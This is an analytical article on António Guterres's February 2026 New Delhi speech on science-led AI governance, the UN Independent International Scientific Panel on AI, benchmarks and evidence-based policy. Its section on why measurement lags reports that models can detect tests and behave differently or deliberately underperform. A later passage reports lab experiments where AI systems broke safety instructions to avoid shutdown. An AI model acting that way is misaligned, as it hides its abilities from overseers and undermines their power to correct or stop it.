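# António Guterres's February 2026 New Delhi speech on science-led AI governance and human control

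## What Guterres said in New Delhi, and where he said it

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave a speech in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 about the role science should play in the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Governance here means the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and others steer how people build and use AI. In about 650 words, Guterres argued that AI is developing faster than anyone can understand it, that governments therefore need shared facts, and that a new UN body of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, would supply them. He closed with a promise about human control, which is people's ability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The UN published the text as a press release, *Science-Based Policy, Not Guesswork, Key to Ensure Artificial Intelligence Serves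 Humanity*.

### Two speeches at one summit

The India AI Impact Summit, organised by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, ran from 16 to 20 February, and the UN scheduled more than 30 events there, according to UN India (2026). Britain, South Korea and France had hosted the earlier summits in this yearly AI policy series. The Indian one was the largest so far and the first in a developing country, according to RTÉ's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). The summit was partly a trade fair. American technology companies announced deals during the week, and India was expecting more than $200 billion of investment over two years. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, according to UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026).

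Guterres spoke twice. At the opening ceremony on Thursday 19 February, he spoke about who owns AI and who can afford it. He told delegates that neither "a handful of countries" nor "a few billionaires" should decide its future (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He asked for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He said this was less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, but that is true only of the very few firms that take in more than $300 billion a year. UN News put the fund in its headline, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

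Guterres did not return to money and ownership in the next day's speech. He expanded on other parts of his opening address: the new panel of experts, his wish to replace "hype and fear with shared evidence", his call for limits on AI that keep people in charge and answerable, and his hope for common safety measures that would work across borders.

The setting was also smaller. Guterres spoke at a side event called "The Role of Science in International AI Governance", which the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies held on the last morning of the summit. Voice&Data (2026) listed three keynote speakers: Guterres, Microsoft's vice chair and president Brad Smith, and Singapore's minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo. But Teo spoke last, and her ministry published her speech as *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026). The transcript in Digital Watch's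 *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) shows the full running order. The host, the author Anil Ananthaswamy, opened with "We cannot govern what we do not understand" and handed over to Guterres, who spoke for about six minutes.

### The argument, claim by claim

Guterres started with the lack of knowledge about AI: "We are barrelling into the unknown." He said AI is moving "at the speed of light", faster than people can "fully understand it, let alone govern it", and that no country can work out its consequences alone because it crosses borders.

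Guterres therefore argued that policy must not rest on guesswork, hype or disinformation. He said governments need "facts we can trust – and share – across countries and across sectors", as UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) reported. A government might trust its own laboratories' findings while its neighbours reject them, and Guterres wanted all governments to work from the same findings.

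The Scientific Panel is his answer to that demand. He described it as independent, globally diverse and multidisciplinary, and promised its first report before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others due in Geneva in July. He said the report would provide a "shared baseline of analysis". In the context of the speech, this seems to mean findings and measurement methods that all countries accept as a starting point, whatever rules they then choose. With that baseline, Guterres said, states could move "from philosophical debates to technical coordination", and their policy would be neither "a blunt instrument that stifles progress" nor "a bystander to harm".

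Guterres then said that once governments know what AI systems can and cannot do, they can replace "rough measures" with "smarter, risk-based guardrails". A guardrail is a rule or technical limit meant to prevent harm from an AI system, and a risk-based one is stricter where the possible harm is greater. He gave no examples of rough measures or smarter guardrails, but he said guardrails should protect people, uphold human rights, preserve human agency and give businesses enough clarity to innovate faster. He was plainly answering people who expect regulation to slow things down when he said that science-led governance is "not a brake on progress" but "an accelerator for solutions". He argued that it helps countries find where AI does the most good and gives them early warning of its effects on children, on labour markets and on public opinion through "manipulation at scale".

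Guterres then turned to relations between countries. He said that trust is strained, technological rivalry is growing, and "without a common baseline, fragmentation wins". Fragmentation means that countries regulate or test AI in incompatible ways, which he expected to "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides". He wanted countries to agree on how to test systems and measure risk. This would create interoperability, meaning that test results or compliance work done for one country could be used in another, even if their laws differ. He described a start-up in New Delhi that can sell its product anywhere "because the benchmarks are shared". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. If a company's results count in every market, it does not have to repeat the tests for each one and, in his words, "safety can travel with the technology".

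In this passage, Guterres described a problem of incompatible policies and technical standards, but the solution he proposed addressed only the technical part. He did not ask countries to adopt the same laws. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but a start-up with excellent results on shared tests could still find its product illegal in some countries.

In the last part of the speech, Guterres turned to human control. "Science informs, but humans decide," he said, and the goal is to make human control "a technical reality – not a slogan". He said this requires "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision", and gave justice, healthcare and credit as examples. Human oversight means that a person reviews what an AI system proposes or does and can change it. He said it also requires clear accountability, "so responsibility is never outsourced to an algorithm". Accountability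 means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision and bear its consequences. Guterres said people must be able to understand how a decision was made, challenge it and get answers.

He ended with the lines that most newspapers quoted, "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence", and the hope that science would make AI "a reliable engine" for the Sustainable Development Goals. These are the targets that UN member states have set for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other areas.

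Guterres's claims about knowledge build on one another and depend heavily on the Scientific Panel. If the experts cannot produce findings that rival governments accept, he has no other source for the facts behind his guardrails or for the agreement behind his common tests. His demand for human control does not depend on the panel. A hospital can require a doctor to review a machine's diagnosis whether or not the UN publishes a report, and even a perfect report would not by itself put a person in charge of a loan decision. Oddly, Guterres called for human control to be a *technical* reality but then listed things that are mostly matters of law and organisation: review by a person, someone to answer for the outcome, and a way to complain. He did not say which technical features a controllable system would need.

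### The rest of the session

Most of the speakers who followed praised the UN effort, and none criticised it. But several mentioned in passing some difficulties for Guterres's argument.

Smith was late, so the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke first. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the evidence on AI risks, and had just joined the Scientific Panel. He said that AI researchers, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or even on how to interpret existing results. Studies that involve people take months, so evidence of harm reaches governments late. He mentioned the psychological effects of chatbots as a recent surprise. He therefore preferred high-level principles that still apply when technical details change, along with technology that helps enforce guardrails where AI is in use.

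Smith came closest to restating Guterres's case from a company's point of view. He said people disagree about solutions because they have never agreed on what the problem is, and that a yearly scientific account of what has changed would help. He was scornful of forecasts, and said he had asked Microsoft's AI research tool to grade past predictions by several well-known people in technology. The average grade was 25 per cent. He did not name the people or explain the grading scheme, so the figure is little more than an anecdote.

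Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, chaired the panel discussion that followed. Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, recalled having to review a couple of hundred publications a day during the COVID-19 pandemic. She said that policy sometimes has to come before the evidence ("You can't wait"), provided that it changes when the evidence arrives. Guterres's speech had put facts first and guardrails after. Swaminathan added that some of the WHO's advice had suited rich countries but not poor ones, and that the organisation's critics had been right about this.

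Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras and a member of the Scientific Panel, had a related worry. He said the stories about children who depend on chatbots "are coming to us from the west", and he asked whether India had any benchmark for how well AI models work in its agriculture. Even in education, where enthusiasm is high, his group's preliminary work had found only that students who used AI more got more out of it, and he could not tell which caused which. If the shared facts are mostly about Europe and North America, a government in Delhi or Nairobi gains less from accepting them.

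Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, illustrated why facts matter to policy. She recalled a 2013 forecast from Oxford that half of all jobs would disappear within ten years, and a later one from Elon Musk that shortened this to two years. Such forecasts would justify planning a universal basic income, but if most jobs will change rather than vanish, as some economists expect, the money should go to training.

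Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, described what India calls a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build rules into the system, as they did with the country's digital identity and payment services. He conceded that the frameworks and technologies for doing this with AI do not exist yet. Sood was not talking about human control in particular, but he came closer than anyone else on the stage to saying how it might be implemented technically.

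Teo agreed with Guterres about fragmentation and thought it was already happening, with "multiple initiatives, frameworks, and institutions" competing. She said countries have largely converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but lack a way to put them into practice. She asked for standard evaluation methods that work under different legal systems.

### What Guterres left out

On 20 February, Guterres named no country or company, proposed no particular rule, and set no deadline except the one for the Panel's report. He also did not mention AI agents, weapons or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system altogether, although Bengio spoke minutes later of machines "potentially smarter than us".

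Guterres's silence about AI agents matters most for his closing promise. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal using software tools, with little or no human input at each step. A court ruling, a diagnosis and a credit decision each concern one person, and there is an obvious point at which someone can review the machine's proposal and refuse it. An agent working on a long task may take hundreds of steps, few of which look like high-stakes decisions on their own, and Guterres's formula does not specify which steps a person should review.

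The omission of weapons is easier to explain, at least in part, because the session was about the Scientific Panel, which deals only with AI outside the military domain. On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the UN Security Council that AI was shaping the choice of targets in war and again called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was also blunter there than in New Delhi about the companies that build AI ("Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable"), and he called for common baselines and independent oversight for the most advanced systems. His tone had begun to change by July, when he told the Geneva meeting that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence,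 Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

### How the press reported it

News agencies mostly led with the end of the speech. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) presented human control as the aim of the Scientific Panel, but Guterres had called it "our goal" and had given the Panel the narrower job of analysis. Radio Algérie's version of the story, *The UN Launches a Commission on "Human Control" of AI* (2026), turned the Panel into a commission on the subject. ANI (2026), an Indian agency, opened with his appeal to use AI for the global good. RTÉ paired the speech with a reply the same day from Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, who said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

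## "Barrelling into the unknown": the pace of AI and the call for less hype and less fear

Guterres argues for science-led governance because much about AI is unknown, but in New Delhi he did not explain exactly what. "We are barrelling into the unknown" could refer to at least three things: what today's AI systems can do; what they do to jobs, schools and elections once hundreds of millions of people use them; or what the systems of 2028 or 2030 will be able to do.

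Closing these gaps in knowledge takes different kinds of work. A laboratory can test an existing system in days. Finding out whether AI takes jobs from young people requires years of hiring and wage records. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so statements about future systems are based on trends and judgement.

Guterres has since put the claim more strongly. In Geneva in July, he said that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone, "including the people building it", could keep up with. According to the United Nations, he also told the members of the Scientific Panel that progress would never again be as slow as it is today, a forecast that a slowdown would prove wrong. The Panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, is the obvious place to check the rest.

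### How fast the systems are improving

One measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks that an agent can finish on its own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks and then estimates an agent's "time horizon", the task length, in expert working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a finding that this length doubles every four to seven months. The Panel's chart shows it doubling every 6.6 months over the longer run and every 4.6 months since October 2024. A separate index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before.

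The best scores on individual benchmarks have climbed steeply too.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Best score in the preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning at PhD level | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
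| CyberGym | Reproducing known security flaws in real software | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% in 2026 |

High scores are narrow evidence, though. An even chance of success is too low for most paid work, and METR's tasks come from software engineering and research, where it is fairly easy to tell whether the result is right. The Scientific Panel listed weaknesses in reliability, factual accuracy, handling physical equipment and completing long, multi-step projects. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers when the task took up to two hours but succeeded less often when it took eight. The Panel warned that newer models would probably do better. Performance also depends heavily on language. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics"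 into "intravenous insecticides".

Guterres's claim is well supported on speed, at least for tasks that researchers can score. The part about understanding is harder to check because nobody has a unit for it. The Panel could plot task length against time, but not how well people understand what the systems do. It gave reasons rather than numbers for its view that measurement is falling behind.

### Why measurement lags behind

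The simplest reason is that the developers hold the data. The companies that build the most advanced systems know the most about how they behave and design most of the safety tests, while government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The Scientific Panel compared this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which are independently assessed. Since the companies already know what outsiders don't, a law that forced them to disclose their results could remove much of this uncertainty without any scientific discovery.

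Tests also become less useful over time. Developers train models on text that can include a published test along with its answers. A model that has memorised the answers scores well without being able to solve similar problems, so test makers keep their questions private. Even a private test stops being useful when models become too good at it. If two models both score 95 per cent, there is barely any way to tell from the test which is better. GPQA Diamond has roughly reached that point.

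A harder problem is that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass and then behave differently in use. A model could also deliberately score low on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions to do so. More disclosure would not solve this, because the developer's own results would be misleading too.

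AI agents are also harder to test than chatbots. Testers can read a chatbot's answers, but to test an agent they have to build a realistic environment with software, files and sometimes other agents, and then watch what it does over many steps. Few organisations have paid for such environments. When several agents interact, they can also fail in ways that tests of each one alone would miss.

These faults distort scores in different directions. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while a model that holds back looks less capable and probably safer. A worn-out test hides real progress. A cautious official therefore cannot correct for these faults by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, and neither optimists nor pessimists can assume that the errors support their view.

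The Panel described ways to assess AI systems better. Besides running more realistic tests, researchers can study a model's internal workings, for example by training a second program to predict from them whether the model is being honest. Companies rarely give outsiders the access this requires. Researchers can also monitor a system after its release through usage data and incident reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep incident databases. No common standard yet exists for analysing usage data without exposing users' private conversations.

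### Effects on society, and forecasts

Much less is known about what AI does to societies. The Scientific Panel cited research in which employment fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the findings may also differ because the American figure covers only young workers.

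The timing of a study can also affect its results. In a 2025 experiment on mathematics teaching with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, students who practised with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, and those with an AI tutor that gave step-by-step hints did 127 per cent better. But in a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse. A ministry that looked only at the practice results would have bought the wrong product. The tutor's safeguards reduced the harm, so the later test also showed that design matters, which no benchmark score for the underlying model could have shown.

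Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. At the low end, economists expect AI to add less than one per cent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario with full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. In a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, most of the disagreement remained even when participants assumed the same speed of AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would adjust. Better knowledge of future AI systems would therefore leave much of the economic uncertainty unresolved.

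The Panel had little evidence about those future systems. It described larger models and early agents in the short term, coordinated networks of agents in the medium term, and "self-organizing and self-improving agents" in the long term, but gave no dates or probabilities. It mentioned reports that AI writes 75 per cent of developers' new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up further progress, and shortages of energy and good data that could slow it down. A government can learn from this which possibilities experts take seriously, but not how likely they are.

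Guterres's phrase is therefore fairest when applied to social effects and the future. It is an exaggeration when applied to existing systems, because people know a good deal about what the best models can do in English on well-defined tasks, and the companies that build them know more than they publish.

### What "less hype, less fear" asks for

Guterres did not define hype or fear. Given his appeal to "facts and evidence", the most useful definition is that both are beliefs stronger than the evidence supports. Hype is overconfidence that AI is powerful or beneficial, and fear is overconfidence that it will do harm. A belief can therefore be hype and still turn out to be true. For example, an executive who promised in 2020 that AI would soon win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad might have had no good reason to say so, even though several systems reached the gold-medal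 standard in 2025.

Hype and fear often come from the same claim. The Scientific Panel warned of "AI washing", false or exaggerated statements about what AI can do, and found it especially common in layoff announcements. A company that blames job cuts on AI can impress investors with its modern technology while frightening workers at other companies. Better evidence about such layoffs would reduce both the hype and the fear.

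Guterres's slogan fits that kind of case. Fear also does harm when it keeps people from useful tools. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. A health ministry that rejected all medical AI because of stories about chatbots would lose that benefit.

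But "more facts" leads to "less fear" only if the facts are less frightening than what people already believe, and sometimes they are more frightening, as in software security. In spring 2026, according to the Panel, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two pieces of malformed data. In the Firefox browser, security fixes rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 as its makers used advanced models to look for bugs. The fixes are good news for Firefox users, but attackers can search for flaws in the same way. Someone who had never thought about AI and hacking should be more worried after learning these facts.

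The Panel also reported that AI systems in laboratory experiments had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. Researchers often construct the situations in such experiments to provoke this behaviour, and the results show that it can happen but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

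A defender of Guterres could reply that he was asking people to stay calm, not to stop being concerned. On that reading, fear means panic, and nobody makes better policy by panicking. This is reasonable, but it makes the slogan much weaker, because it then has no bearing on how seriously governments should take any particular danger. That depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. Someone who learns that the chance of a disaster is one in fifty, not one in two, should be less afraid, but no aviation authority would license an aircraft with a one in fifty chance of crashing.

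### The evidence dilemma

If measurement is slow and some of the possible harms are serious, governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late. The Scientific Panel calls this an evidence dilemma and judges it "serious but not insurmountable". The argument depends on four premises, some of which hold in more cases than others.

Rules that ban or restrict something clearly need evidence, because a government that has misunderstood a danger may restrict the wrong thing. A government needs much less evidence for a rule that only makes companies report accidents or test results. It needs a reason to think there might be a problem, but it does not need to know the answer in advance.

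Evidence takes time to gather, as Bengio had said in New Delhi about studies that involve people. In the experiment in Türkiye, for example, the researchers had to wait before they could see what the students had retained. Automated tests of a model's skills are far quicker, so the delay is worst for social and psychological effects.

AI changes while researchers study it, and how much this matters depends on what they study. A finding about what a model can do may be out of date within months. A finding about how people respond to flattery from a chatbot should remain useful when the next model appears, because it is partly about people, who change slowly. The evidence that takes longest to collect may therefore also last longest, which eases the dilemma somewhat.

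Waiting can cause irreversible harm. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot get the copies back. The Panel also linked "sycophantic" chatbots, which reinforce what users already believe, to documented deaths. But some mistakes are easy to reverse, as when a hospital stops using a poor scheduling program or a school cancels a subscription. Where governments can easily reverse a mistake, trying something and watching the results is often better than a ban or a long wait.

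The dilemma is hardest when all four premises hold, for example when a developer is about to release the weights of a model that might help people build dangerous weapons. The Panel named this area among its evidence gaps. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop harmful biological agents, but the size of the risk is poorly understood. A government that waits for clearer evidence in effect allows the release, but if it forbids the release, it may deprive researchers and companies of a useful model because of a risk that turns out to be small.

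### Ten months between reports

The timetable of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI illustrates how quickly evidence can age. The Panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page. That is about ten months after the first report. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will grow over that time by a factor of about 2^(10/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

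If task length doubles every seven months, it grows about 2.7-fold in the ten months between the two reports. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 5.7-fold. An agent that could do a task of one eight-hour working day when the first report came out could, by the second, do a task of nearly three working days on the slower trend, or more than a working week on the faster one.

The gap is somewhat longer, because a report's data is already out of date when the report is published. The benchmark chart in the preliminary report stops in spring 2026, so an official who consulted it in April 2027, just before its replacement, would be using data about a year old. Over twelve months, task length would grow 3.3-fold on the slower trend and eightfold on the faster one.

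Uncertainty about the growth rate also matters more over time. The faster trend is about twice as high as the slower one after ten months and about six times as high after two years (64-fold growth against 11-fold). Both trends fit the range the Panel gave. This is one reason why a precise account of today's systems is so little help in predicting those of 2028.

There are good objections to treating this as a measure of how useless the report will be. The trend might slow. The Panel also plans to update the report during the year and publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects. And a report that gives a rate of change ages better than one that gives only the latest score, since readers can extend the trend and check it against new results. But the announced briefs cover subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and would not necessarily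 include new capability figures. A frequently updated page with a few key measurements would help more with this problem.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

AI researchers have argued over what Guterres's wish for policy based on facts should mean in practice. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist then at Stanford University, and many colleagues defended the idea in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They wanted policy to draw on scientific understanding and to speed up the production of evidence. Among other things, they proposed that governments encourage testing before release, make large developers more open about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

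*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) shows how such evidence would work. In it, Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the extra harm that a model makes possible compared with existing technology. If a chatbot explains how to write a fraudulent email, researchers should compare that with what a criminal could already do using a search engine and a template. Without that comparison, a government may restrict a model for giving out information that any library holds, and fail to fix the real weakness, such as poor bank security.

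*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, responds to the wider movement for evidence-based AI policy. It agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that have already happened and are simple to measure are easier to study. Companies decide what to disclose and pay for much of the research. A lack of evidence may therefore reflect who has looked and what they looked for, and may be a poor guide to whether a danger exists.

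They also pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is a good warning about motives, but it does not settle whether the more speculative AI risks are real. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was disputing it. Much of the evidence about future AI systems is missing because the systems do not exist yet, so more research can be necessary even when a company asks for it in bad faith.

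The two sides' practical proposals overlap a great deal. Casper and his colleagues listed 15 goals for regulation that would mainly help governments find and study risks, including model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Most of these would be compatible with the proposals in *Science*. Such rules are also the best answer to the evidence dilemma, because they require relatively little evidence to justify and they produce more of it.

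People still disagree about who should carry the burden of proof if the evidence remains thin after everyone has looked. Uncertainty favours release if critics must show that a system is dangerous, but delay if the developer must show that it is safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft generally must. Guterres did not take a side in February, although his sequence of facts first and guardrails after suited the position of Bommasani's group. In November, according to Xinhua, he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers had to answer for them, and that AI should meet "the same standard". Taken literally, that would put much more of the burden on developers.

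Some experts think talk of catastrophe is itself the problem. Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They distinguished what a model can do in a test from what people use it for. They also feared that drastic measures against a speculative superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with ordinary accidents and misuse.

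The preliminary report supports part of this. The Scientific Panel noted that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories, and it expects AI's economic benefits to require similar changes. But the argument about slow adoption is much weaker for security, because a criminal can start using a suitable model to look for flaws in a hospital's software the day it appears, even if the hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI. The argument also offers little reassurance about chatbots, which more than a billion people already use every week.

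On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump played down warnings from AI executives, saying that the United States already had guardrails to regulate AI companies and hold them responsible, according to *联合国秘书长警告AI风险* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Guterres responded to the warnings two days later at a press conference in New York.

### "Runaway artificial intelligence": the remarks of 16 September

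Ahead of the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN General Assembly, Guterres devoted nearly half of his remarks to AI. He listed "three existential threats": runaway artificial intelligence, the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to a UN News report that appeared in Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). This looks like a reversal of his February call for "less fear".

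Part of the difference comes from how the press reported the phrase. The headline of Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) suggests that he meant machines that escape human control. The direct quotation in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) is only "runaway artificial intelligence", which could mean either a loss of control over AI systems or technology that is developing too fast for governments. Guterres used the word in the second sense in Geneva in July, when he said that AI was "advancing at runaway speed". His September remarks, which were mostly about the pace of development and competition between countries, fit that sense at least as well.

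"Existential" is also ambiguous. Researchers who study AI risk usually keep the word for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Few people would call inequality existential in that sense, so Guterres was probably using the word loosely for the most serious threats. He had also used it in January 2025, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the climate crisis and an unlimited expansion of AI could be existential threats. He evidently saw no conflict between that warning and his call for "less fear" a year later.

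The two statements are compatible if fear means believing more than the evidence supports. The evidence had also changed between February and September. The Scientific Panel had found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But the Panel's wording was more cautious than Guterres's, because it described catastrophe only as a possibility and did not rank AI beside climate change. By his own February standard, he should have explained how he got from a possible catastrophe to an existential threat.

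The explanation he did give relied on testimony. Xinhua reported him as saying that more and more of the people who build AI were warning about it, and that governments must not ignore them, especially those on the front line. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. According to Cailian Press (财联社), he had said the week before that he had resigned partly because people in the field seriously believed AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Executives of several large companies had also called for slower development.

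Such warnings are evidence, because insiders have seen models and test results that outsiders have not, and companies keep much of their data private. But even insiders' sincere beliefs are weaker evidence than measurements, since insiders may be wrong or may have interests of their own. An executive's warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also promote it. The sensible response is to ask for the test results behind the warning, which requires the kind of disclosure that both sides of the dispute over evidence-based policy support.

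Guterres's proposals in September were close to those of February. He again wanted guardrails and international cooperation, and again pointed to the Scientific Panel as the source of evidence. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reported that, a week later, he told the General Assembly the central threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself. His willingness to discuss slowing AI down was new in September. He suggested that countries should work out when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards, and said that anyone who wants development to slow "when risks become too great" needs more than good intentions. But he did not call for a pause, and warned that voluntary pauses would fail if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied".

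That condition is hard to apply because countries would have to agree on which measurement shows that the risk is too great, and then trust the result. With current methods, the developer may hold the data, the test may have leaked into the model's training, and the model may behave differently because it has detected the test. Such a limit would need better tests than anyone now has, and countries would have to agree on it before a system crosses it.

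## The UN scientific panel as a source of shared facts

When Guterres spoke in New Delhi, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had not yet met. Its 40 members had taken office eight days earlier and had no findings or working methods yet. At that point, people could base their trust in the Panel only on how the UN had set it up.

### Origin and mandate

Guterres created a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and in September 2024 it proposed a scientific panel and a new policy dialogue, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Member states accepted both proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology within a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. By the UN's count, most countries, 118 in all, had until then taken no part in any influential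 international process on AI governance.

The General Assembly settled the panel's details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The United States demanded a vote on a different resolution that morning but not on this one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, without representing a government or employer. Each year they write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report and present it at the Global Dialogue. They can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape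 Global Governance* that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. He previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

The Panel's task is to bring together existing research. The resolution gives it no laboratory and no right to demand data from companies. If only the developer has tested a model for some dangerous ability, the Panel can point out the lack of independent results but cannot produce them itself.

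The resolution also limits the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of malicious chemical and biological technology use. The line between military and non-military AI is hard to draw, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an army as easily as a criminal gang. A government that relied on the Panel alone could underestimate the total risk from such a model.

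The Panel's mandate may end before its members' terms expire on 11 February 2029. The General Assembly can decide the Panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Governments that dislike the first reports could use that review to change or end the mandate.

### Choosing the members

Guterres chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the UN's telecommunications agency, its education and science agency UNESCO, and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the Inquirer reported. The resolution required him to consider expertise, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. He could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. An American delegate complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had selected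 the panel.

The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote, so the votes in favour came from about 61 per cent of the membership.

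Ukraine supported the Panel, but its representative objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and a possible conflict of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists only one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, who is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. His Sberbank title suggests that he runs an AI unit rather than the bank, so Ukraine's description was probably exaggerated. But the concern about conflicts of interest extends beyond Neznamov, who is far from the only member whose employer has a stake in the Panel's conclusions.

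### Conflicts of interest and the approval of reports

Every candidate had to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on who reviews them or when a member must stay out of a discussion. It is stricter about donors, calling for voluntary contributions "that are made public".

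Other scientific bodies do more to disclose or review their experts' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, keeps disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

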